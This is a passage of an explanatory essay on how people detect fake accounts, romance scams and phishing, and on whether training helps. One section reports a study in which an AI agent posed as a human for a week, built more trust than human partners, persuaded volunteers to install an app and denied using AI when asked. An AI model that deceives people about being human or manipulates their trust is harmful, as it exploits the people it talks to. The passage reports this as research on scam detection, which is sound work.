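Combining the two beat either alone, but only narrowly beat the software. The software also had an advantage that a platform facing a new campaign would lack, because La Gatta and colleagues had retrained it on labelled accounts from the same experiment. Before that, most of the detectors did little better than guessing, and the participants were more accurate than any of them. (*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles* also gives an F1 of 0.80 for another way of combining people and software, but the precision and hit rate listed beside it imply 0.74.)

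These precision figures depend on the share of accounts that are bots. One detector labelled every account a bot and was 51% accurate, so about half the accounts tested must have been bots. If 12% were bots, the precision of the best combination would fall from 87% to about 47%.

The differences between groups are the least reliable part of the paper. La Gatta and colleagues report that people over 35 did better than younger ones, and that people with a bachelor's degree or less scored 0.54 while those with a master's or more scored 0.07. But when weighted by group size, the education scores average about 0.15 and the gender scores about 0.45, although both cover the same 86 people. Either at least one set is wrong, or the researchers calculated the two differently. The less educated group also had only 14 members. People who followed and liked more bots were better at detecting them, but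 this may be because they came across more bots to report.

### Real people mistaken for bots

In the same experiment, participants reported 77 accounts as bots at least once, and 35 of those belonged to other human participants. If only active participants attracted reports, about four in ten of them were reported within five days.

On an ordinary platform, where bots are rarer, an even larger share of accusations would be wrong. Kats and Sharif cite an estimate that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. At those rates, only 20–31% of the accounts their participants flagged would be bots.

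People expect more bots than that. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked participants what share of social media accounts were bots. The average guess was 32%, and it rose to 38% after participants had tried to sort bots from people. The study had no control group, so some of that rise may have come from asking the same question twice. Someone who believed the 32% figure and was as skilled as Kats and Sharif's participants would expect about 55% of their flags to be right, roughly twice the share that actually would be. Participants were poor judges of their own ability. Their confidence before the task explained about 1% of the variation in accuracy, and their confidence afterwards was unrelated to it.

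People are more likely to accuse an account of being fake when they disagree with it. In *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020) had 656 people judge Twitter profiles with political personas. Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots, and Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans. *Not our kind of crowd!*, a study of American Twitter users, also found that partisanship distorted people's ability to identify bots.

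This seems to conflict with the finding in *Duped by Bots* that people judge opponents' accounts more accurately. Both could be true if people examine opponents more closely, and so catch more of the other side's bots but also accuse more of its real members. Their accuracy, measured by d', would still rise if the increase in hits outweighed the increase in false alarms.

Pooling votes protects real people from being wrongly flagged only if the voters' mistakes are independent. The testers in *Social Turing Tests* worked alone and had no stake in the answer, and their groups wrongly flagged at most one real profile in 50. But members of a political forum share opinions and read one another's accusations before making their own, so ten of them calling an account a bot may be little better evidence than the first person's guess.

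## Why do people caught in catfishing and romance scams not notice?

On a public platform, other users' replies can expose a fake account, but a romance scammer usually moves the target into a private chat that nobody else can see. There the target sees far more of the impostor than participants in most experiments do, often several messages a day for months. Even so, many victims recognise the fraud only after they have paid, and some not even then.

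Most of what researchers know about this comes from victims' own accounts. *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013) is based on interviews with 20 people, 16 of whom had lost between £300 and £240,000. Their fake relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years. *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (Whitty, 2015) added 200 posts from an online support group and an interview with an officer of the UK's Serious Organised Crime Agency.

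*Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) reviews 50 studies and identifies ten models of how romance scams unfold, some with only a few steps and one with 16. Nearly all include contact, trust-building and a request for money. Most put the steps in a fixed order, although scammers often go back and repeat them. In Whitty's account, a scammer whose request fails returns to courtship and tries again later.

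### Contact

At first, the main warning sign is that the person seems too good to be true. Victims described photographs that looked like a model's, and women of 30 or younger writing to men over 50. The men admitted to Whitty that they were unlikely to attract such a partner in ordinary life but hoped it was possible.

*Who can spot an online romance scam?* tested how well people judge profiles at this stage. After reading a definition of the scam, 261 people in the UK sorted 20 dating profiles, half of them scams. They caught 67% of the scams and wrongly flagged 32% of the genuine profiles, for a d' of about 0.9 and no bias toward either answer. That is close to what Kats and Sharif found for Twitter bots. The test was probably easy, because a website's moderators had already identified the scam profiles, including one in which a "contractor" from Virginia wrote that he was searching for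 "my lost ribs".

People who took longer were more accurate, as were those who had spotted a scam before and those with less romantic beliefs about love. Together, the measured traits explained only 13% of the variation in accuracy. The link between time and accuracy seems to conflict with McKenzie's finding that unlimited time didn't help people judge social media profiles, but people in the dating study chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful.

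Scammers then try to get the target off the platform. Victims in Whitty's research said the scammer declared love within a week or two and asked to switch to email or instant messaging. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed people who had worked inside scam compounds in Southeast Asia. One survivor said workers persuaded targets to delete their dating apps as proof of commitment, because the workers knew their accounts would soon change. A target who had kept the app might have seen the "partner" disappear from it. Targets who leave the platform also no longer see its fraud warnings or any public replies to the account.

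The insiders also said that workers quickly drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Scepticism therefore protects people partly because scammers decide they aren't worth the time. Because doubters are dropped early, the people who reach the later stages are more trusting than those the scammers first contacted.

### Trust-building

During the weeks or months that follow, the clearest sign is that the victim never meets the partner. Whitty notes that people who meet through dating sites usually see each other in person within weeks. The scammers promised to visit, then said that their army service had been extended, that business was keeping them abroad, or that they couldn't afford the ticket. Some used a webcam so that they could see the victim without being seen. Whitty advises people to insist on meeting within a month and to move on if the other person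 makes excuses.

A refusal to appear on video is now a less reliable sign of a scam. At least three quarters of the 34 insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards described practices such as brief "verification" calls with a swapped face. A target who asks for a video call may get one and become more convinced that the person is real.

Each oddity on its own has an innocent explanation, and the scammer supplies it. Suppose, for illustration, that one online match in 100 is a scammer and that each oddity is twice as likely to come from a scammer as from a genuine person. If the oddities are independent, then

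$$\text{odds of a scam after } n \text{ oddities} = \frac{1}{99} \times 2^n$$

In this calculation, the chance of a scam is 24% after five oddities and 72% after eight. But a target who accepts each excuse and then forgets it never adds the oddities up, so their estimate stays at 1%. Accepting the excuses is sometimes reasonable. A real soldier posted abroad would be hard to meet, hard to reach by video and hard to check, so these signs tend to occur together even when the person is genuine. One good cover story can explain several of them, which makes them weaker evidence than the calculation assumes.

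Many of the victims Whitty studied asked for proof, but the scammer supplied it, in the form of boarding passes, official-looking letters and news from the country where the partner claimed to be. This contradicts what some psychologists had suggested, that strong emotion makes fraud victims attend to the attractive parts of a message and ignore the facts. One woman thought it strange that an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, and it reminded her of the well-known Nigerian email fraud. When she asked, the scammer added a Nigerian ambassador to the story. Another victim's sceptical friend gave in after the scammer sent a huge box of flowers, and the victim then started sending money.

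Whitty attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Someone in love with a person who may not exist can relieve that discomfort by giving up the relationship or by finding a reason to dismiss the evidence of a scam. *Online romance scams and victimhood* (2019) makes the related argument that victims sometimes break the ordinary rules of sound belief, but in ways peculiar to romantic attachment.

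People who aren't in love can be fooled too. In *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury*, a therapist who helps scam victims admitted finding the messages convincing. But most of Whitty's interviewees said a friend or relative had told them it was a scam, so outsiders often could tell. Interviews with victims can't show how often friends give the same warning about genuine online partners, because they include no genuine couples.

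### The request

Scammers often begin by asking for something small, such as perfume, a phone or a contribution to an air fare. Someone who has paid once finds it harder to refuse the next request, partly because refusing would mean admitting that the first payment was a mistake. The scammer then invents a crisis with a deadline. One woman had an hour and a half to send £2,500 to release bags held in Ghana, and she ran to the bank to get an overdraft. Another paid over £90,000 in a weekend after about a month of messages. If the target refuses a large sum, the scammer may claim to have found most of it and ask only for the rest.

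Victims also keep thinking they are about to meet the person. For example, a victim buys a plane ticket for the scammer, who then claims there was an accident on the way to the airport. Whitty compares this to a gambler's near win, which encourages another try. For most of these victims, the prize was the relationship rather than money.

Romance-baiting scams, which end in a fake investment, use success in the same way. The victim puts in a small sum, sees a profit on the screen and can often withdraw real money. A withdrawal is a good way for a cautious person to test whether an investment is genuine, but it fails here because the scammers are willing to lose a little money to gain a lot. One victim told Gressel and colleagues that they had refused to invest for a long time. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort, and then asked for help managing his own account,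 which involved no risk to the victim. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı et al., 2026) argues that these scams also exploit people's wish to improve themselves, which fits the insiders' description of investment advice offered as mentoring.

By this stage the victim may see anyone who interferes as an opponent. Scammers often teach victims to lie to their banks, the fraud researcher Elisabeth Carter said in an interview with Mastercard, and the victims come to see the bank as a barrier. Some of the women in Whitty's research were afraid to go to the police because their "partner" had told them that part of the money was not entirely legal. Others grew fond of the scam's supporting characters. One victim said she still missed her friendship with the fictional diplomat.

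Cross (2023), in *I knew it was a scam*, studied 1,015 reports to Scamwatch, Australia's fraud-reporting service, from people who had lost money. They realised it was a scam for five kinds of reason: a further request for money, something about the messages, a check the victim made, something the offender did, or being told by someone else. In Whitty's interviews, victims usually learned of the scam from the police, but that may be partly because SOCA, a UK law-enforcement agency, introduced some of the participants. Some victims were drawn back in even after learning of the fraud. A scammer might confess and claim to have fallen in love during the scam, or pose as a police officer who could recover the money for a fee.

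### Who is targeted, who pays and who recognises it

Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) reports a poll in which 98% of Americans suspected that scammers had targeted them, and three in ten said they had lost money or personal information. For the same investigation, the Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE interviewed 58 people who had lost money to online scams. They were aged 32 to 90, came from all income levels and included doctors and IT professionals.

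It is harder to say who falls for romance scams in particular, because findings differ between samples. Research summarised in *Who can spot an online romance scam?* found that victims tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women who scored higher than other people on impulsivity and trustworthiness, and lower on kindness. But Whitty's 2013 paper cites research in which men were as likely as women to be victims. In *Men in their twenties hit hardest by romance fraud*, an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, Cavaglieri reports that more young men appear in UK police data, while women tend to report higher losses. Reported figures also depend on who feels able to come forward, and many victims are too ashamed to do so.

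Some people report romance scams without having lost money. Australians made 3,432 reports in 2025, according to CQUniversity's *Love-bombing and pig-butchering*, and Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre counted 1,330 people with losses, or about 39%. CQUniversity's average loss of A$8,360 "per victim" divides the total by all the reports. Among people who lost money, the average was about A$21,500. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan cite 494 registered cases in the Netherlands in 2023, of which 264, or 53%, involved a loss. These percentages don't measure the chance that a target will pay, because people who ignore a first message rarely report it.

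*In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,864 people from the general population of the Netherlands about 11 kinds of fraud, including dating fraud. It analysed answers from 243 victims and 958 near victims, who had encountered a fraud attempt but not fallen for it. Of the near victims, 69% said they had recognised the fraud from what they knew about fraud, 26% mentioned distrust, and only 8% had looked for more information.

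Junger and colleagues report that people who mentioned knowledge of fraud were less likely to be victims, while those who mentioned any other strategy were more likely to be. The second finding doesn't show that the other strategies fail, because near victims were explaining what had saved them, while victims were saying what might have prevented the loss. For example, a quarter of the victims who thought the loss was preventable named seeking information, but as something they wished they had done. Most of the frauds in the survey were also much quicker than a romance scam, so being able to recognise a fake web shop may not help someone recognise a fake partner after six months of contact.

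Samples made up only of victims have the more basic problem that they can show which signs were present in a scam, but not how often the same signs occur in honest relationships, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from them. Victims also describe the signs after learning the truth, when they see an odd remark from months earlier differently. People who still believe in the relationship are missing from the samples, apart from rare cases such as one of Whitty's interviewees, whose scam was still going on. People usually discover everyday lies late too, and Junger and colleagues cite a figure of 14.9% for the share caught at the time of telling.

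### Catfishing without a request for money

Some people run false identities for company, attention or amusement and never ask for money. Researchers have studied their targets much less than the targets of romance scammers. The closest evidence comes from people in Whitty's studies who lost no money but still described themselves as victims. Many of them were devastated. But the impostors in those cases were after money, and the targets escaped before paying or had none to send.

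In one of these cases, a man left a scammer after two weeks, when she said she was stuck on a business trip to Nigeria and needed money. During the interview it became clear that a second scammer, supposedly in Romania, was also deceiving him. She had waited more than a year before asking for money, and he had come to trust her. If requests for money often make people realize they are being deceived, a catfisher who never makes one may go undetected for longer. The other triggers in Cross's list, such as a failed check or a friend's warning, would still apply.

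### Inside the compounds

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* examines how much of the work in romance scams an AI could do. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. Most of the insiders (115) were low-level workers, mostly survivors of human trafficking whom the compounds had forced to scam. The other 30 included managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists.

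In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building. The other 13% took the money, managed the staff, laundered the proceeds and ran the technology. The paper sometimes gives 87% as the share for scam labour in general, but the figure comes from this division alone. Specialisation does seem to be common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers.

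In a handover, a different person takes over as the victim's partner in the middle of the relationship. Grant and MacLeod's judges had to notice such a switch, but unlike victims, they knew one was coming. The compounds make the switch harder to notice by giving all their workers the same scripts and character notes. AI probably helps hide it too. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish messages into a chosen style and draft replies. None described an AI running the whole trust-building stage, which they said was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper.

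### Seven days with a human and an AI

To test whether an AI could do that stage, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers didn't know an AI was involved. The agent used Anthropic and OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. Both partners followed a plan based on real scams but kept the conversation platonic.

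On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The researchers then measured trust with standard questionnaires. Results for the 22 people who finished were:

| | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the app | 46% | 18% |
| Share of the volunteers' messages | 70–80% | 20–30% |
| Overall trust | Higher (p = 0.007) | Lower |

The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust and the feeling of connection, and was not statistically significant on the scales for reliability and online trust. Volunteers described the AI as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive".

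The difference in compliance is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because only about 10 people agreed to the AI's request and 4 to the human's. The same people answered both requests, so whether the difference is statistically significant depends on how many agreed to both. It is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's.

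Several features of the design also make it hard to say what caused the gap:

- The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and far stronger motives, so a real compound might have done better.
- The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons. The human suggested a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, which its character had mentioned two days earlier as a project of a friend. Some volunteers may simply have wanted one app more.
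- Volunteers exchanged far more messages with the AI. Its success may have come from giving them more attention, which a compound could also achieve by hiring more people.
- Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so installing an app may have felt like part of the study. A stranger online wouldn't have had that advantage.

The volunteers also had to keep chatting, whereas a real target can stop replying. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out, mostly for lack of time or interest, and those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed it. Most were educated and came from a university's circles. Above all, installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending money to a stranger, so 46% isn't an estimate of how many people would fall for an AI-run scam. The experiment does show that an AI could pass as a person for a week, with people who had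 no warning, and win at least as much trust as a briefly trained human. (The paper also tested model disclosure and content filters, with poor results.)

### Why could 20 of 22 name the AI afterwards?

After the trust questionnaires, the researchers told the volunteers that one of their partners had been an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. By guessing, a group would do at least that well about once in 16,500 tries. The formula for side-by-side choices gives a d' of about 1.9, as good as that of the people who sorted phishing emails.

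Yet during the week almost nobody had concluded that their partner was an AI. Some volunteers had wondered, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all decided it was human. When the AI forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, an apology for being forgetful was enough to satisfy the volunteer. One volunteer asked the partner directly about using AI and believed his reply that he was typing between work projects. This looks like Levine's probing effect.

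Gressel and colleagues think the most likely explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as obvious once one knows it. On this view, the volunteers looked back at oddities they had overlooked or excused and reinterpreted them as signs of a machine. The researchers compare this to scam victims, who often see the warning signs only after the truth comes out.

Hindsight can explain why the signs felt obvious to the volunteers, but it can't explain why their answers were right, because they chose before the researchers revealed which partner was the AI. If the two partners had left the same impression, volunteers who looked back on the week with suspicion would have picked the human as often as the AI.

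A better explanation is that the signs were there all along, but the volunteers had no reason to suspect anyone or to compare their partners. The announcement gave them both reasons. It told them for certain that one partner was an AI, so they only had to decide which one. It also came from someone other than the suspect. In the earlier formula, the share who notice is s × H. Volunteers who had doubts during the week counted towards s, but H was close to zero among them because the partner explained the doubts away. When the researchers asked, H rose to 91% for the same people and the same messages.

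Results from the other experiments are consistent with this. Yan and colleagues' participants, who didn't know for certain that an AI was present, had a d' of only 0.12 when judging their teammates, though they had chatted for ten minutes rather than a week. But warning and comparison aren't enough. Judges in Jones and Bergen's test had both, and still identified GPT-4.5 as the AI only 27% of the time when it was playing a persona. Either Gressel's AI must have left better clues, or a week must have given people more chances to notice them.

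The announcement may also have partly given away the answer. It described the AI as "designed to build trust", and most volunteers had trusted the AI more than their other partner. A volunteer could have chosen the partner who had tried harder to win them over without noticing anything machine-like. The experiment had no group with two human partners, which would have shown whether people name the friendlier one even when neither is an AI. It also offered no "neither" option, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate.

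In a stronger test, researchers would tell some volunteers only that a partner might be an AI, give others two human partners, and let everyone answer "neither". They could also ask some volunteers for their answer halfway through the week, before the volunteers had grown attached. If people still did well, lack of suspicion would explain why victims don't notice, and a warning from a credible source might make them suspicious. But most of the victims Whitty interviewed had such a warning from a friend or relative and dismissed it. The volunteers had known their partners for a week and had no money at stake, so they had much less to lose by believing the researchers than those victims had by believing a friend or relative.

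## Do training and warnings make people harder to fool?

The volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' experiment could pick out the AI once the researchers told them that one of their partners was a machine. Training and warnings are meant to put people on guard before anything goes wrong. Employers send staff simulated scam emails, and government agencies and consumer groups publish tips and short courses for the public.

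A fair test of a training course includes genuine messages as well as fakes, to show whether people have become better at telling them apart (sensitivity, d') or have only changed how readily they call a message fake (threshold, c). It also retests people later and records what they do when they don't know they are being watched. Hardly any trial does all of this. Online experiments usually measure false alarms but not everyday behaviour, and workplace trials mostly do the reverse.

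### The Spot the Troll quiz

The Spot the Troll Quiz is a free online tool that shows eight social media profiles, some genuine and some created by Russia's Internet Research Agency. After each guess, it points out the signs, such as extreme content, a young and attractive profile picture or a lack of personal information. In *The Spot the Troll Quiz game increases accuracy*, Lees, Banas and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 2,847 Americans to take the quiz or play the video game Snake. Everyone then judged eight new Twitter accounts. Four belonged to real volunteers, and Twitter had banned the other four as Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan government operations.

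The averages that Lees and colleagues report give these rates, from which one can work out a rough d' and c:

| | Played Snake | Took the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Trolls called trolls | 49% | 66% |
| Real people called trolls | 38% | 49% |
| d' | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| c | +0.17 | −0.18 |

Quiz takers caught a third more trolls than Snake players did, but they also accused about 30% more of the real people. Their d', which measures how well they could tell trolls from real people, rose by 0.13, while their threshold for calling an account a troll shifted by 0.35. The quiz therefore made them much more suspicious but only slightly better at telling the two apart. If 5% of accounts were trolls, 6.5% of the accounts Snake players flagged would be trolls, compared with 6.6% for quiz takers.

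Some people gained more than others. Republicans and independents got better at telling trolls from real people, while Democrats, who were better to begin with, did not reliably improve. Older participants did worse overall but gained as much as younger ones. The quiz also made people less confident that they could spot fake accounts, as its makers had intended. (Its makers, at Clemson University, include several of the researchers.)

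To study behaviour, Lees and colleagues looked at 505 Twitter users who had posted their quiz scores in autumn 2020. These users retweeted about 26% less afterwards. But they didn't retweet significantly fewer posts from accounts that later disappeared from Twitter, which would have been a noisy sign that they were choosing more carefully. They had also chosen to take the quiz and publish their scores, and Lees and colleagues followed them for only about three weeks.

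### A score, a video and a warning

Kenny (2023, *Improving Social Bot Detection Through Aid And Training*) compared three kinds of help for people judging whether 60 Twitter personas were bots: a score showing how likely each persona was to be a bot, a training video on what to look for, and a warning about social bots. The score improved people's judgements and reduced their overconfidence in both of Kenny's experiments. The video helped somewhat less, and the warning had no effect.

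A general warning that some accounts are fake doesn't identify which ones. It can improve detection only by making people look harder, which helps only if they already know what to look for. This may be why a warning helped in *Phishing for the Truth*, where people who knew the study was about phishing took longer over each email and were better at telling phishing emails from real ones. Most people know something about suspicious emails, but many are unsure what a bot is.

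The score may have helped less than it appeared to, because Kenny again relied on machine-learning models to decide which personas were bots. If the score came from similar software, people who copied it would have been marked right even where the software was wrong. But the help did affect what people said they would do, since they were rarely willing to share content from a persona they had labelled a bot, even when they agreed with the content.

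### Short courses on official messages

The clearest gain in skill comes from a lesson about the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits and which scammers often impersonate. In *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, Robb and Wendel (2021) randomly assigned a nationally representative American sample to one of four groups. One group practised on three genuine and three fake messages, and after each guess saw tips laid over the message. They could hover over links and open the email's header, as in a real inbox. The other three groups read either the same tips as plain text, the SSA's existing warnings, or an article about internet addiction. The test had seven fake messages and five genuine ones.

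The interactive lesson took about four and a half minutes. People who took it caught more fakes and trusted genuine messages as much as before, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Robb and Wendel had designed the trial to detect a gain of 9%, and early results showed a much larger one. The lesson also helped people spot fake Amazon messages, which it hadn't covered.

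The training didn't carry over to letters or text messages, which makes sense because it taught people to check addresses and links. Those are close to what Donath calls assessment signals, since a scammer can't easily send mail from the real agency's domain. A text from an unknown number, sent by someone claiming to be a niece, has no header to check and may have no link. The signs in the troll quiz are mostly conventional signals, because a troll can change a profile picture or invent a few personal details in minutes.

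*Enhancing Trust in the Social Security Administration* (DeLiema, Robb and Wendel, 2022) tested people on fake and genuine websites as well as emails. The lesson helped with both, but more with emails. People tested after 19 days had lost some of their improvement in spotting fakes but kept most of their improvement in recognising genuine messages. People who had lost money to impostors before gained no more than anyone else.

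Burke and colleagues tested lessons about investment fraud, which aim to help people recognise a bad offer, not a false identity. The plan that Burke and Perez-Arce (2019) registered as *Educational Interventions to Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* assigned participants to a short video, a text or nothing. Half of those who had a lesson would get another in the other format three months later. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) report that the lessons meaningfully reduced susceptibility and that the effect lasted at least three months after a reminder. In a summary of the trial, Burke, Perez-Arce and colleagues (2021) add that the initial effect faded over time.

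Fraud education doesn't have to make people distrust everything. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which well-timed lessons increased trust in digital financial services among very small Nigerian businesses. But these trials mostly tested people on sample messages, offers or knowledge, so they can't show how many frauds the lessons would prevent.

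### When an impostor contacts people without warning

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, studied how people respond when they don't know they are being tested. Posing as an invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force", they contacted 644 older people around Chicago, with an average age of 86, about suspicious activity on their benefits file. They sent everyone letters, emailed the 223 people with an email address on record, and had a live agent phone everyone up to twice.

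Most people (68.5%) neither answered the phone nor called the agency. Another 15.1% spoke to the agent but were sceptical, and 16.4%, just over half of those who talked to the agent, engaged without scepticism. About 12% of the 644 gave away personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

The emails had much less effect. Of the 223 people who got them, 143 opened one and 8 clicked the link (3.6% of those emailed). An email is easier to ignore than a caller, but the study can't establish that text is safer than a phone call. The people with email addresses may have differed from the rest, and an agent on the phone can press for an answer. A few people may also have read the email and then phoned or typed in the web address instead of clicking.

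Yu and colleagues' results suggest who might need training, although they did not train anyone. The people who engaged without scepticism scored lowest on awareness of scams, even when the researchers left out people with dementia. The FINRA Foundation's *Exposed to Scams*, a survey report from an American investor education charity, also links prior knowledge of scams to lower susceptibility. Knowledge may protect people, or careful people may read more about scams.

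### Phishing exercises at work

Workplace phishing exercises are the largest source of field evidence. An employer sends its staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and records who clicks. In "embedded training", anyone who clicks goes straight to a lesson.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, with simulated phishing emails over eight months. A randomly chosen control group saw only an error page if they clicked. Four other groups got a lesson, either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the email they had clicked. Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. Click rates varied far more between emails, from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to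 30.8% for one about holiday policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference, since people who had just taken it clicked as often as people who had taken it long before.

One reason is that people mostly skipped the lessons. More than half of the embedded sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24%. People who had finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who had been offered one but hadn't finished it. Finishing a static lesson had no such benefit. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive content helped, and that the difference wasn't only due to careful people being more likely to finish. But answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to a button, so the people who finish interactive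 lessons may still be more careful. Even if the lessons caused the whole 19% difference, they would probably explain less than half of the overall reduction in clicks, because employees finished only 16–24% of the interactive sessions.

The rest may come from the reminder. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees of a large company and separated the effect of the lesson from the effect of getting caught. Among people who had already failed a test and could still fail another, 7.9% of the control group, who never learned they had failed, entered their login details in response to all three emails. The figure was 0.7% for people who got a lesson and 1.5% for people who got only an email telling them they had failed and might face compulsory training. The difference between the last two is not statistically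 significant. In interviews, almost everyone said they had not read the lesson. Offering rewards for reporting phishing didn't help.

These results seem to contradict an earlier and larger study by the same group. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight emails to 14,733 employees over 15 months. The half who got embedded training entered details or enabled a dangerous attachment 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times for the untrained half. The interval between emails may explain part of the contradiction. The emails in the later study were sent over a few weeks, while those in the 2021 study were about two months apart on average. Previous research suggests that the effect of an exercise lasts 10 to 30 days, so in the 2021 study a reminder could have worn off before the next email arrived.

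That would explain why training didn't help, but not why it did harm. Lain and colleagues suspect that the training gave employees a false sense of security. Of the employees who remembered the training page, 43% said seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails.

A study at an American university also suggests that a lesson after a mistake can backfire. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 192,840 simulated emails sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff who clicked on one email were shown a lesson, and they clicked on the next email 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap exists because some people are more prone to clicking than others. After allowing for this, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson still raised the chance of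 clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The estimate depends on a statistical model because there was no group that clicked without seeing a lesson. Lesson pages that used emotional framing or explained how to report an email largely removed the effect, while pages with an annotated copy of the email made it slightly worse.

Counting clicks on fake emails can't show whether staff got better at spotting fakes or just became more suspicious of all email. An employee who stopped opening links altogether would count as a success in all these trials, even if they also ignored real emails from colleagues.

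### Warnings attached to a suspicious message

Warnings work much better when they appear on the suspicious message itself. In the 15-month study, Lain and colleagues also tested warnings placed above the simulated emails. Employees clicked 3,964 times without a warning, 1,427 times with a short one and 1,289 times with a longer one that gave reasons. Both warnings cut clicks by about two thirds, and the extra detail made no significant difference.

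Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, compared 11 measures in a trial with 7,044 email accounts at a German university hospital. They counted how many people used the fake login page, because many people click out of curiosity and go no further.

| Measure | Fall in use of the fake login page |
|---|---|
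| Sending the email to spam, or an explicit phishing banner | 81–94% |
| Disabling the links in the email | 61% |
| "External" tag on both the subject line and the sender | 58% |
| "External" banner | 53% |
| Warning page after a click | 44% |
| "External" tag in only one of those places, or hiding the sender's display name | Little or none |

"External" tags appear on every email from outside the organisation, most of which are genuine, so they carry little information. A phishing banner appears only when software has found something wrong. Like Kenny's bot score, it gives readers evidence they would not have found alone. Banks try to do the same with warnings at the moment of payment.

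In both trials, however, the researchers decided which emails would carry the banner. In ordinary use, banners appear only on messages the software suspects. If the software flagged half of the phishing emails that reached people, a banner that stopped 81–94% of logins would prevent only 41–47% of logins overall. People also get used to warnings and stop noticing them, especially if many are false.

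### Reporting as a group

Even a small rate of mistakes is dangerous for an organisation, because an attacker may need only one person. If each of n people independently has a chance p of giving away their login, then

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Tolsdorf and colleagues estimate that each recipient has a 6.5% chance of falling for the attack within the first 12 hours, so 69 emails are enough for a 99% chance that at least one person does.

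The same formula helps defenders, because one report can be enough to expose an attack on everyone. Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. They estimate that if 100 employees got the same phishing email, 8 to 25 would report it, and the first report would probably come within five minutes. Staff kept reporting at a steady rate for 15 months.

Most reports were false alarms. Of the 7,191 reports about real mail, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters, so about 18% concerned anything worse. The workload was still manageable because software sorted the reports and left the IT department with about 1.5 a day. When false alarms take so little work to handle, it makes sense to encourage suspicion even if people's skill doesn't improve.

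Training can improve reporting even if it does little to reduce clicks. Hydari and colleagues found that lessons explaining how to report were among the better ones. But reporting works as a defence only if many people get the same message, or at least have a common place to report it, and the target of a romance scam gets messages that nobody else sees.

### Training against AI-written messages

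Newer trials involving AI have good results, but they are small or don't test lasting skill. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes a pilot in which people who used an adaptive, customised course did better than those who took a commercial course from the security company Mimecast. All the participants came from an academic setting, and the pilot can't show whether they would do better in their own inboxes months later.

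In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), participants recognised 88% of messaging scams without AI help and 97% with it, and they also raised fewer false alarms with the help. If half of the scenarios were scams, the reported figures imply that false alarms fell from about 9% to 6% and that d' rose from about 2.5 to 3.4, a large gain in skill for the person and the AI together. As with the bot score, the gain may disappear when the person no longer has the AI's help.

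It is less clear whether a course can teach people to recognise AI prose. Jakesch's readers didn't improve with immediate feedback. Russell's five experts seem to have learned by using AI for writing almost every day, which is much more practice than a course offers. AI-written spear phishing (messages tailored to one person) also makes clumsy wording a less useful sign of fraud. Lessons about sender addresses and links should stay more useful, since these don't depend on who wrote the text.

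### How much is a small improvement worth?

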